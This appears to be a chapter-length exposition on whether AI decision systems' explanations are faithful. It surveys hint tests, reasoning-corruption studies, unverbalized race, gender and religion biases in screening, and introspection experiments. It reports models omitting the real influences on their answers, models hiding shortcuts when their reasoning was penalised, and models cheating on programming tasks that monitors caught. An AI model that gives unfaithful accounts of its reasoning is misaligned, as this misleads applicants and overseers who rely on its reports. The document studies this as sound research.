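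The five top performers that the baseline missed sold to narrow business markets and had little presence on the web. A network that had learned to favour well-known companies would tend to reject companies like these five, and an investor who knew only that it had found 6 of the 11 top performers would have no reason to suspect this.

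## When a system's stated reasons are not its real ones

Unlike Altman's network, a language model that screens applications will give reasons when asked. If those reasons were reliable, an investor could find out about a proxy just by asking. Researchers have tested their reliability mainly by setting up cases where they know what influenced a decision and checking whether the model mentions it.

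### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it would satisfy a reasonable reader, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier definition of faithful reasoning as reasoning that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

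The toy screener rejects a first-time founder who writes long answers and whose company is not growing. "You have not run a startup before" would be a plausible explanation, since many investors like experience, but it is unfaithful, because the screener also rejects an experienced founder with the same company and the same long answers. "Your company is not growing" is faithful, because the founder would have gotten an interview if the company were growing. Lack of growth is also a true reason for the experienced founder's rejection, but that founder could also have gotten an interview by writing short answers. An explanation that mentioned only growth would be true but would omit the effect of answer length, which is the strangest part of the rule.

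Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that both stages of a language model's training, learning from existing text and learning from rewards, score each output separately. The first raises the probability that the model assigns to a desired output for a given input, and the second raises the average reward for the outputs the model produces. Neither compares an explanation with the same model's decisions on other inputs. A model that screens founders' applications could falsely write "I gave no weight to the founder's name" and still get full marks, because the grader would need to see its decision on the same application under another name to detect the falsehood.

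Ordinary training may produce faithful explanations, but it gives no direct reason to expect them. Pres and colleagues propose adding a term, φ(x1, y1, x2, y2), that scores two outputs together, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. For the screener, x1 and x2 would be the two versions of the application, and y1 and y2 would be the model's responses to them.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the internal computations one of its models used to add 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum while the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The mismatch is harmless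 here because both methods give 95 and anyone can check the sum, but a founder's score can't be checked this way.

People also give reasons that are not their real ones. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. They were not lying, and a model can also give an unfaithful explanation without intending to deceive.

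### Planting a hint

One test adds an influence to the question and checks whether the model admits to it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Read the model's chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint.

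If a model changes its answer when a hint is added to an otherwise identical question, the hint is the likely cause. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their written explanations gave other reasons.

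Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test on two models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not a reason for more trust.

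Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models or studies mean little.

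Many of these models write a long reasoning text and then a short answer, and a user may see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it. In 55.4% of cases, only the reasoning text contained such words. Both texts contained them in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The 55.4% figure may be too high, since the search counted words like "source" and "pattern", which can appear in a long text for other reasons. The difference is still large enough to matter to anyone who reads only the answer.

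Hint tests are artificial, because few prompts in real use contain a note about what a professor thinks. They also lump together very different kinds of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A low overall rate of acknowledgment might therefore mostly reflect omissions that nobody would mind.

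### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

A model's answer may not depend on the chain of thought that precedes it. Lanham and colleagues tested this by interfering with the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one experiment, they cut off the chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. If the model gave the same answer after an early cut as it did with the full chain, the later sentences had probably made no difference.

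In another experiment, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of the whole population that own at least four. It correctly multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. Its answer to this question clearly depended on the written steps.

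The results varied widely by task. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model hardly needed to reason about the science questions, since it got 96% of the easiest set right with or without a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without reasoning.

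A model's stated reasoning can be true even if its answer does not depend on it, since the model might have worked out the answer first and then written a correct derivation. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe what went on inside the model, so they could rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but could not confirm that an explanation was faithful.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked more closely at difficulty. They took questions a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, then gave a wrong answer.

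| Task | Accuracy before any corruption | Wrong answer after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the mathematics problems were corrupted by changing numbers or operations, and the other tasks with misleading statements. A further experiment suggests that difficulty matters more than the type of corruption. Misleading statements led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time in school mathematics, while changed numbers did so 64.5% of the time in harder arithmetic.

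According to Jia and Mu, the written reasoning reveals little about the answer on easy tasks, and on hard tasks an error takes effect before anyone monitoring the text can step in. The second problem seems less serious for a screener, since a reviewer can usually read the reasoning before the firm acts on the decision.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time from the output of 16 models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, this changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. For GPT-5.4 judging whether a review was positive or negative, the answer changed 0.1% of the time. They call such reasoning decorative, but repetition could also explain the result. GPT-5.4 gave five reasons why a review reading "very, very slow" was negative, any one of which would have been enough.

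Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems without a chain of thought and 96% with one, yet removing a single sentence from the chain changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The model needed the chain as a whole, but hardly any single sentence in it. The researchers also asked a different model to explain why each of its steps was necessary. It wrote more steps, but the share that affected the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

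### Changing one fact about an applicant

Judging an application is probably more like judging a review than solving an algebra problem, since a model can find respectable reasons for either decision. Researchers can test for hidden influences by giving a model pairs of applications that differ in one respect. If the decision changes, they check whether either explanation mentions the difference.

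Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés, changing the applicant's name to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple setting this worked, and the models treated the paired applicants almost equally. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The differences persisted when the researchers deleted all the phrases about diversity from the company description.

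Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning about job applicants for keywords and had another model review it, but neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 had changed its decision when the name changed, and none of its explanations acknowledged a demographic factor. Removing the names would not necessarily eliminate the bias, because the models also favoured applicants whose résumés mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college.

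#### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might affect a decision, without seeing any decisions. For each factor, a language model then rewrites many applications in two versions, one that makes the factor prominent and one that removes or reverses it. The system under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor an *unverbalized bias* if it meets two conditions:

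- *Causal influence.* Among the applications on which the two decisions differ, significantly more go one way than the other.
- *Non-verbalization.* In those same cases, the system's reasoning cites the factor as a justification no more than 30% of the time.

The first condition is needed because a language model's decisions vary somewhat from run to run. Suppose 60 applicants get an interview only in the version with the factor, and 55 only in the version without it. Chance could easily produce that split, but it almost certainly wouldn't produce a split of 100 to 15. The effect size is the difference between the two numbers divided by the number of pairs, so with 1,000 pairs, a split of 100 to 15 is an effect of 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points.

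Under the second condition, dismissing a fact from the application as irrelevant counts as citing it, but repeating the fact does not. The language model that checks the reasoning agreed with human judges 84% of the time, and the 30% threshold allows for its mistakes. The threshold also means that a fact classed as "unverbalized" may still be mentioned in some cases.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, it rejected the first version, citing the applicant's ratio of debt to income as a decisive problem, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and someone who read either one alone would probably have found it sensible. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage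 points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on loan, university admissions and hiring decisions. The hiring task used 1,336 inputs for a software engineering job, based on Karvonen and Marks's résumé data. The table gives the unverbalized biases they found in the hiring task, in percentage points. Some models have a range because the same bias appeared in several versions of the test, such as changing a first name or a pronoun.

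| Model | Towards women | Towards applicants with signs of being Black, mainly names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

A dash can mean that the effect was too small to detect, or that the model cited the factor too often for the bias to count as unverbalized, so it does not show that the model was unbiased. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish-speaking applicants by 4.0 points, although the job description did not mention languages.

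The other tasks produced effects of similar size, from 1.5 to 6.0 points. The two Gemma models were more likely to approve loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, a preference that a conventional audit of race and gender would miss. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic effects favoured minorities.

Some of these results are less certain than others, since the 95% confidence interval included zero for about a third of the biases. The rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor, although an automatic check discarded 42% of the proposed factors, partly to prevent this. The method can find only biases that a language model proposes. When Arcuschin and colleagues deliberately gave a model secret biases, their system detected 85% of them and always got the direction right, which is good evidence that the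 method works, at least for biases someone has thought to test.

Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to the people who use their method to decide whether a factor is unfair. A model whose responses mention a factor may still be influenced by it. Grok 4.1 Fast's responses often included speculation about applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions they described those backgrounds as irrelevant. They mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The definition of an unverbalized bias counts Grok's disclaimers as mentions, so it would exclude a bias that Grok's responses denied.

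### When written reasoning is more reliable

According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), Emmons and colleagues (2025) responded to the earlier failures by arguing that the models concealed what influenced their answers when doing tasks that didn't require written reasoning, where the text could be a justification for an answer they already had. If a model cannot do a task without writing out its steps, they argued, those steps have to contain at least some of the reasoning that produces the answer. This fits the results on algebra and other hard problems, and Emmons and colleagues found written reasoning highly informative in their own experiments.

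Bürger and colleagues show that the reply does not cover everything. Their tasks included a difficult medical diagnosis, and they looked at cases in which a model almost never reached the correct answer without written reasoning (less than 1% of the time). They then compared how often it reached that answer with and without a particular fact about the patient. If p1 is the rate with the fact and p0 the rate without it, then at least

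(p1 − p0) / p1

of the correct answers must have depended on the fact. Suppose that a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it does not. Then sex influenced at least 0.10 / 0.50 = 20% of its correct answers, and a faithful set of explanations should mention it at least that often.

In the actual experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and one clinical fact influenced at least 24%. Both influences were almost always missing from the written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues explain how this can happen even when a model needs to reason in writing. For example, the model may need several written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then factor in the patient's age in a single internal computation that does not appear in the text.

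One hypothesis, from a study of only four models, is that a factor will show up reliably in a model's written reasoning only if the model needs many consecutive written steps to deal with that factor in particular. If it is right, this is a problem for screening, because a model can respond to a name without working anything out. A reviewer might reasonably trust a model's written calculation of a startup's growth rate and still learn nothing about whether the founder's name affected the score.

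The research organisation METR argued in 2025, by Young's account, that a model's reasoning text can be informative even when it is not fully faithful. Bürger and colleagues note that monitors reading such text have been highly reliable at catching models that cheat on programming tasks. An investor who reads in a screener's reasoning that a founder seems too old has learned something important, but learns very little if the reasoning does not mention age.

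Readers can also misjudge which parts of the text mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step by having a model finish the problem 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. In one geometry problem, the model checked for a mistake twice, in almost the same words. The first check had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than chance but missed many of them. Training a model to do this helped a good deal when the final answer was wrong but only a little when it was right.

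Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

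## Whether a language model can observe its own workings

A model can describe its decision rule correctly without having observed anything about it. For example, a language model that screens applications might say, when asked, that it favours growing companies. This may be true, but the model's training text contains a great deal about investors, most of whom favour growing companies, so it might well give the same answer if growth made no difference to its decisions. Such an answer would not reveal a more unusual rule. A report counts as introspection only if it is accurate because the internal state it describes caused it.

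### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state:

- *Accuracy.* The description must be true. The model that added 36 and 59 by two parallel paths, and then described carrying the 1, fails this.
- *Grounding.* The description must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, is right, but it fails if it is only repeating what training taught it.
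- *Internality.* The state must influence the description inside the model, and not through text the model has already written. A model fails if it works out that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules by reading its own strange replies.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model must register internally that it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose that researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love", and ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the push then supplies "love". The sentence is true and grounded, but the model registered nothing about itself before the word came out.

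Lindsey has no direct evidence that any model meets the last criterion. The experiments test for it indirectly, with questions that a model could not answer correctly just because an internal state had affected its wording. For example, pushing a model towards the concept "love" may make it write about love, but does not by itself make it answer "yes" when asked whether anything unusual is happening.

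An investor who wants to know a screening rule could probably do without the last criterion. Grounding matters much more, because the investor can't learn the rule from a description that would stay the same if the rule changed.

### Planted preferences

To check a self-report, researchers need to know what the model really goes by. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this problem by planting the preferences themselves. They invented 100 agents, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The agent chose the option with the higher score:

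score = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + … + w5 × a5

Here each *w* is a weight and each *a* is the option's value on that attribute, converted to a common scale. Suppose there are only two attributes, and Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and 20 for floor area. A condo with values of 0.2 and 0.5 scores −12 + 10 = −2, and a larger one with a higher ceiling, with values of 0.9 and 0.9, scores −54 + 18 = −36, so Macbeth chooses the first.

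Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two finished OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each agent. The training data never included the weights. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for each agent and used those choices to estimate the weights it was applying. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, so the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly.

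In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making an agent's decision and to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The models' earlier choices were not in the conversation, so they could not infer the weights from them. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models were using at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Squaring these correlations shows that the reports account for about 29% and 25% of the variation. That is far better than chance, but an auditor could not rely on any single reported weight.

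Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them, and general knowledge about home buyers would not help a model guess his preferences. But where a model had not fully learned a planted weight, it might have kept some ordinary preference that common sense could guess. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked the original models, without the fine-tuning, to report weights for the same decisions. Their reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only .10 and −.01, so common sense explains very little of the accuracy of the fine-tuned models' reports.

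The researchers next trained the models to report these weights. They showed each model the correct weights for 50 of the agents, tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. Plunkett and colleagues know of no correlation higher than about .80 for people describing their own weights.

A real screener's preferences come from its ordinary training, so the last experiment used 100 new agents whose preferences nobody had planted. For example, the models chose between two cereals as they predicted Jean Valjean would. Training in self-report raised the correlations from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is closer to what an investor needs, but it is weaker evidence that the models can observe their own workings. What a model had already learned about Jean Valjean would shape both its choices and its reports, and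 the training may partly have taught it to express that information in numbers.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim to have shown introspection in any of these experiments. The fine-tuning that changed the models' choices might also have made them likely to report matching weights without introspection, in which case the choices and reports would agree because they had the same cause. One test would be to change the weights the models use in choosing by some other means and see whether the reports change too.

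### What a model knows that an outsider does not

If a model can observe itself, it should describe itself better than an outsider with the same evidence, an advantage researchers call privileged access. In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested for it by training models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer. Plunkett and colleagues report that each model in that study predicted its own answers better than other models could.

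A model might do this by simulation, working out the answer internally and then picking out that answer's second character. This would give it an advantage over an outsider, but it would not reveal why the model reached that answer. A screening model with this ability could predict that it would reject a certain founder, but anyone could learn that by submitting the application.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a further doubt. A model may predict itself best simply because no other model in the comparison resembles it closely. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting weights. One experiment used pairs of sentences, S1 and S2, of which only one was grammatical. The quantity

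log P(S1) − log P(S2)

measures how much more likely a model is to write the first sentence than the second. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other.

If a model has privileged access to its own workings, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The models were good at picking the grammatical sentence, whether judged by their answers or by their probabilities, but the correlation between the two was never above .25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also showed no advantage.

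These models were not trained to report on themselves, and Song and colleagues accept that larger or closed models might do better. Knowledge of grammar may also be harder to report than the reasons for a decision. Even so, the study shows that beating an unrelated model is weak evidence of self-observation.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested grounding directly, by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports changed. The method is called concept injection:

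1. Record the model's activations on text that involves a concept, such as text in capital letters.
2. Subtract its activations on similar text without the concept. The difference is a list of numbers, *v*, that stands for the concept.
3. While the model processes an unrelated prompt, add α × *v* to its activations at one layer, where α sets the strength.
4. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts", and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.

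When Lindsey injected the difference for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best of the models tested, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time with the right layer and injection strength. They almost never reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, and that a model may invent other details, such as calling the thought "overly intense", even when it names the concept correctly.

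In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The model's account therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text, which is good evidence of grounding. But someone who tampers with a model's activations may also get it to accept an output as intentional when it would otherwise call it an accident.

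### Noticing only that something is unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results show less than they seem to. Their first objection is that a model can pass some of the tests by using the input alone. For example, Ji-An and colleagues sort sentences about good and bad behaviour into two groups according to the model's activations, then show the model some sorted examples and ask it to sort new ones. A model could succeed by reading its activations, or just by detecting that one group is mostly about bad behaviour.

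In one version of the test, Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did at least as well as the model, although they used only the words' initial representations and none of the model's later processing. In another version, the researchers broke the link between the groups and the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group. Likewise, if an application is full of growth figures, a model screening it could guess that growth mattered without any access to how it made the decision.

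Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same. But in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept, but leave its activations unaltered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection in this condition too. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated text, altered activations and no intervention, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Lindsey's Claude models might have done better, but the researchers had no access to their activations.

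Models' wrong answers also suggest that they can detect an injected concept without having access to its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. At the best layer for detection, the Qwen model reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies. It named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had some access to the injected content, its wrong guesses should at least have resembled the right answers.

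Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection before the model began its reply. This hardly affected how often the model detected the injection, but at later layers it sharply reduced how often the model mentioned the concept. They conclude that the model registers a disturbance, and that when it names the concept correctly, this is usually because the injection is still pushing the text towards that concept. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

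Some of the reports were false. At one injection setting, the Qwen model claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. Its detection rate at that setting was higher, so a general tendency to answer "yes" does not explain the whole effect.

### How a model detects a change

Later studies have looked for the mechanism. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They found "gate" features, patterns of activity that push the model towards answering "no" by default. An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, each providing weak evidence of a disturbance. Together these features suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". When the researchers returned the gate features to their normal levels, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model names the concept using largely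 separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

The study also casts doubt on a more mundane explanation, that some injections happen to push the model directly towards answering "yes". If so, reversing an injection should push it towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between them, in one direction and then the other. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

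This ability depends on how developers train the model. A version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, became able to distinguish the two cases after preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. Training can also suppress detection. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal signal that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect Gemma had learned to deny having thoughts. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing influenced it.

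Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, set a harder task. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions in a fixed text, or at none, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Three models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. One of them, a Llama model, also named a position in more than a third of the trials in which nothing was injected.

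Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group of heads strongly affected whether a model reported a change, and one or two later heads affected which position it named. The researchers then ran the models with the first group's outputs from an injection at one position and the later heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the later heads 38% to 40% of the time, and the position used for the first group 3% to 5% of the time.

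In reply to Singh and colleagues, Zou and colleagues say that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and does more than translate it directly into words. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. A model that can locate a change knows more than that something is unusual, but knowing where the change is doesn't explain why the model made a decision.

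Locating the change may not be very hard either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected changes into one of nine sentences that a version of OLMo was processing. The model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, got 99.1%. Even in a network with random weights, a probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% in a control with shuffled labels. An injection therefore leaves an easily read trace that spreads through the network, and a model can report it without being able to inspect its computations more generally. These injections were also four times the size of a typical activation, and a founder's name would presumably leave a much fainter trace.

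### Training a model to explain itself

Since models are poor at explaining themselves by default, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained them to do it, using the results of experiments on the models as the correct answers. One task, close to what an auditor would ask, was to predict whether removing a planted hint from a multiple-choice question would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. The researchers trained both a copy of Qwen3-8B and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make this prediction. In a second task, the models predicted the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations with those from another input.

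| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Removing a hint: exactly right | Replacing activations: exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained Qwen model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer changed in about half of them. Training made a large difference, and Qwen learned to explain Qwen better than Llama did.

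This advantage may come from similarity rather than self-observation. In a third task, models described what kinds of text activate a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. The trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, but two close relatives, an earlier version and one trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The table includes no close relative of Qwen, so it cannot show whether one would have done as well as Qwen itself. An accurate explanation from a closely related model might be just as useful to an auditor.

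Accuracy on the training tasks may not be enough to show that a model can observe its own workings. Rubin and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which models reported an internal signal accurately by relying on other information correlated with it. Such reports could be wrong if the correlation no longer held. Training on cases where researchers had altered the signal reduced the problem. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings, people must still check a model's explanations against more rigorous tests.

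### What "just ask it" would require

An investor could learn a screening rule by asking the model only if the model's description changed whenever the rule did. If a language model followed the toy screener's rule, and someone altered its parameters so that long answers no longer cancelled out a founder's experience, the model would have to stop describing that effect without anyone retraining it to do so. The models' reports in Plunkett and colleagues' study were fairly accurate, but nobody has shown that they would pass this test.

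The model would also have to report influences that are a normal part of its processing. In the injection experiments, it has to detect a disturbance, but a proxy learned in training can affect every decision the model makes, so there may be nothing unusual to detect.

The description would also need the right form. Plunkett and colleagues asked for one weight for each of five named attributes. Across the toy screener's eight kinds of applicant, growth and experience each raise the interview rate from one in four to three in four, while answer length leaves it at one in two. A summary with one weight per fact would therefore give growth and experience equal weights and length a weight of zero. A model that reported those weights would get a perfect score on the correlation test, but its report would omit that length determines which of the other two matters. A question about named attributes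 also would not reveal a feature that nobody had thought to name.

Finally, the investor would need a reason to believe the description when no one already knows the rule. Training on planted preferences could provide one if the resulting accuracy carried over to founders' applications. In Plunkett and colleagues' study, the accuracy carried over to new agents, but those agents were making the same general kind of choice. Without such a reason, a model's answer can still suggest what to test. If a screener replied that long answers cancel out experience, the investor could compare its decisions on two applications from an experienced founder without growth, identical except for the length of the answers.

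## Models built to be readable

An investor who screens applications with a short, visible rule has no need to ask a model what it goes by. For the toy screener, two lines are enough:

1. If the answers are long and the company is growing, interview.
2. If the answers are short and a founder has run a startup before, interview.

Everyone else gets a rejection. The eight kinds of applicant, written in the order *g*, *r*, *l*, divide up as follows.

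| Line that applies | Kinds of applicant | Decision from the list | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101, 111 | interview | 2 |
| 2 | 010, 110 | interview | 1 |
| neither | 000, 100, 001, 011 | no interview | 0 |

The network interviews anyone with a score of at least 1, so the list and the network agree in all eight cases. The investor could replace the network with the list and lose only the distinction between scores of 1 and 2, which would matter if it used the scores to rank people. Anyone reading the list can also see that the rule oddly depends on answer length, and ask whether it should.

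### Rules, points and curves

The two lines above form a rule list, a series of if-then conditions in which the first one that applies determines the prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a real example, which predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest.

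This looks like something a person made up, but a program called CORELS found it in data from Florida. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. For the toy screener, with all eight kinds of applicant equally common, the two-line list costs 0 + 0.02. Dropping the second line would get two kinds out of eight wrong and cost 0.25 + 0.01, so the line stays.

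A points system adds up small whole numbers. One of Rudin's examples estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets a point for being 18 to 24 at release, loses a point for being 40 or over, and can get up to three points for past arrests. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 0 means 26.9%, and 1 means 50%, rising to 95.3% for a total of 4. A 22-year-old with no past arrests scores 1, and can work that out on paper.

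An additive model replaces the points with curves:

score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fk(xk)

Here b is a constant, each x is one input, and each f is a curve that training fits to the data. The curve for a company's age, for example, might rise for two years and then level off. Because the curves are added together, a person can plot each one and read off exactly how much it contributed to any applicant's score. Caruana and colleagues used a model of this general kind when they found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia.

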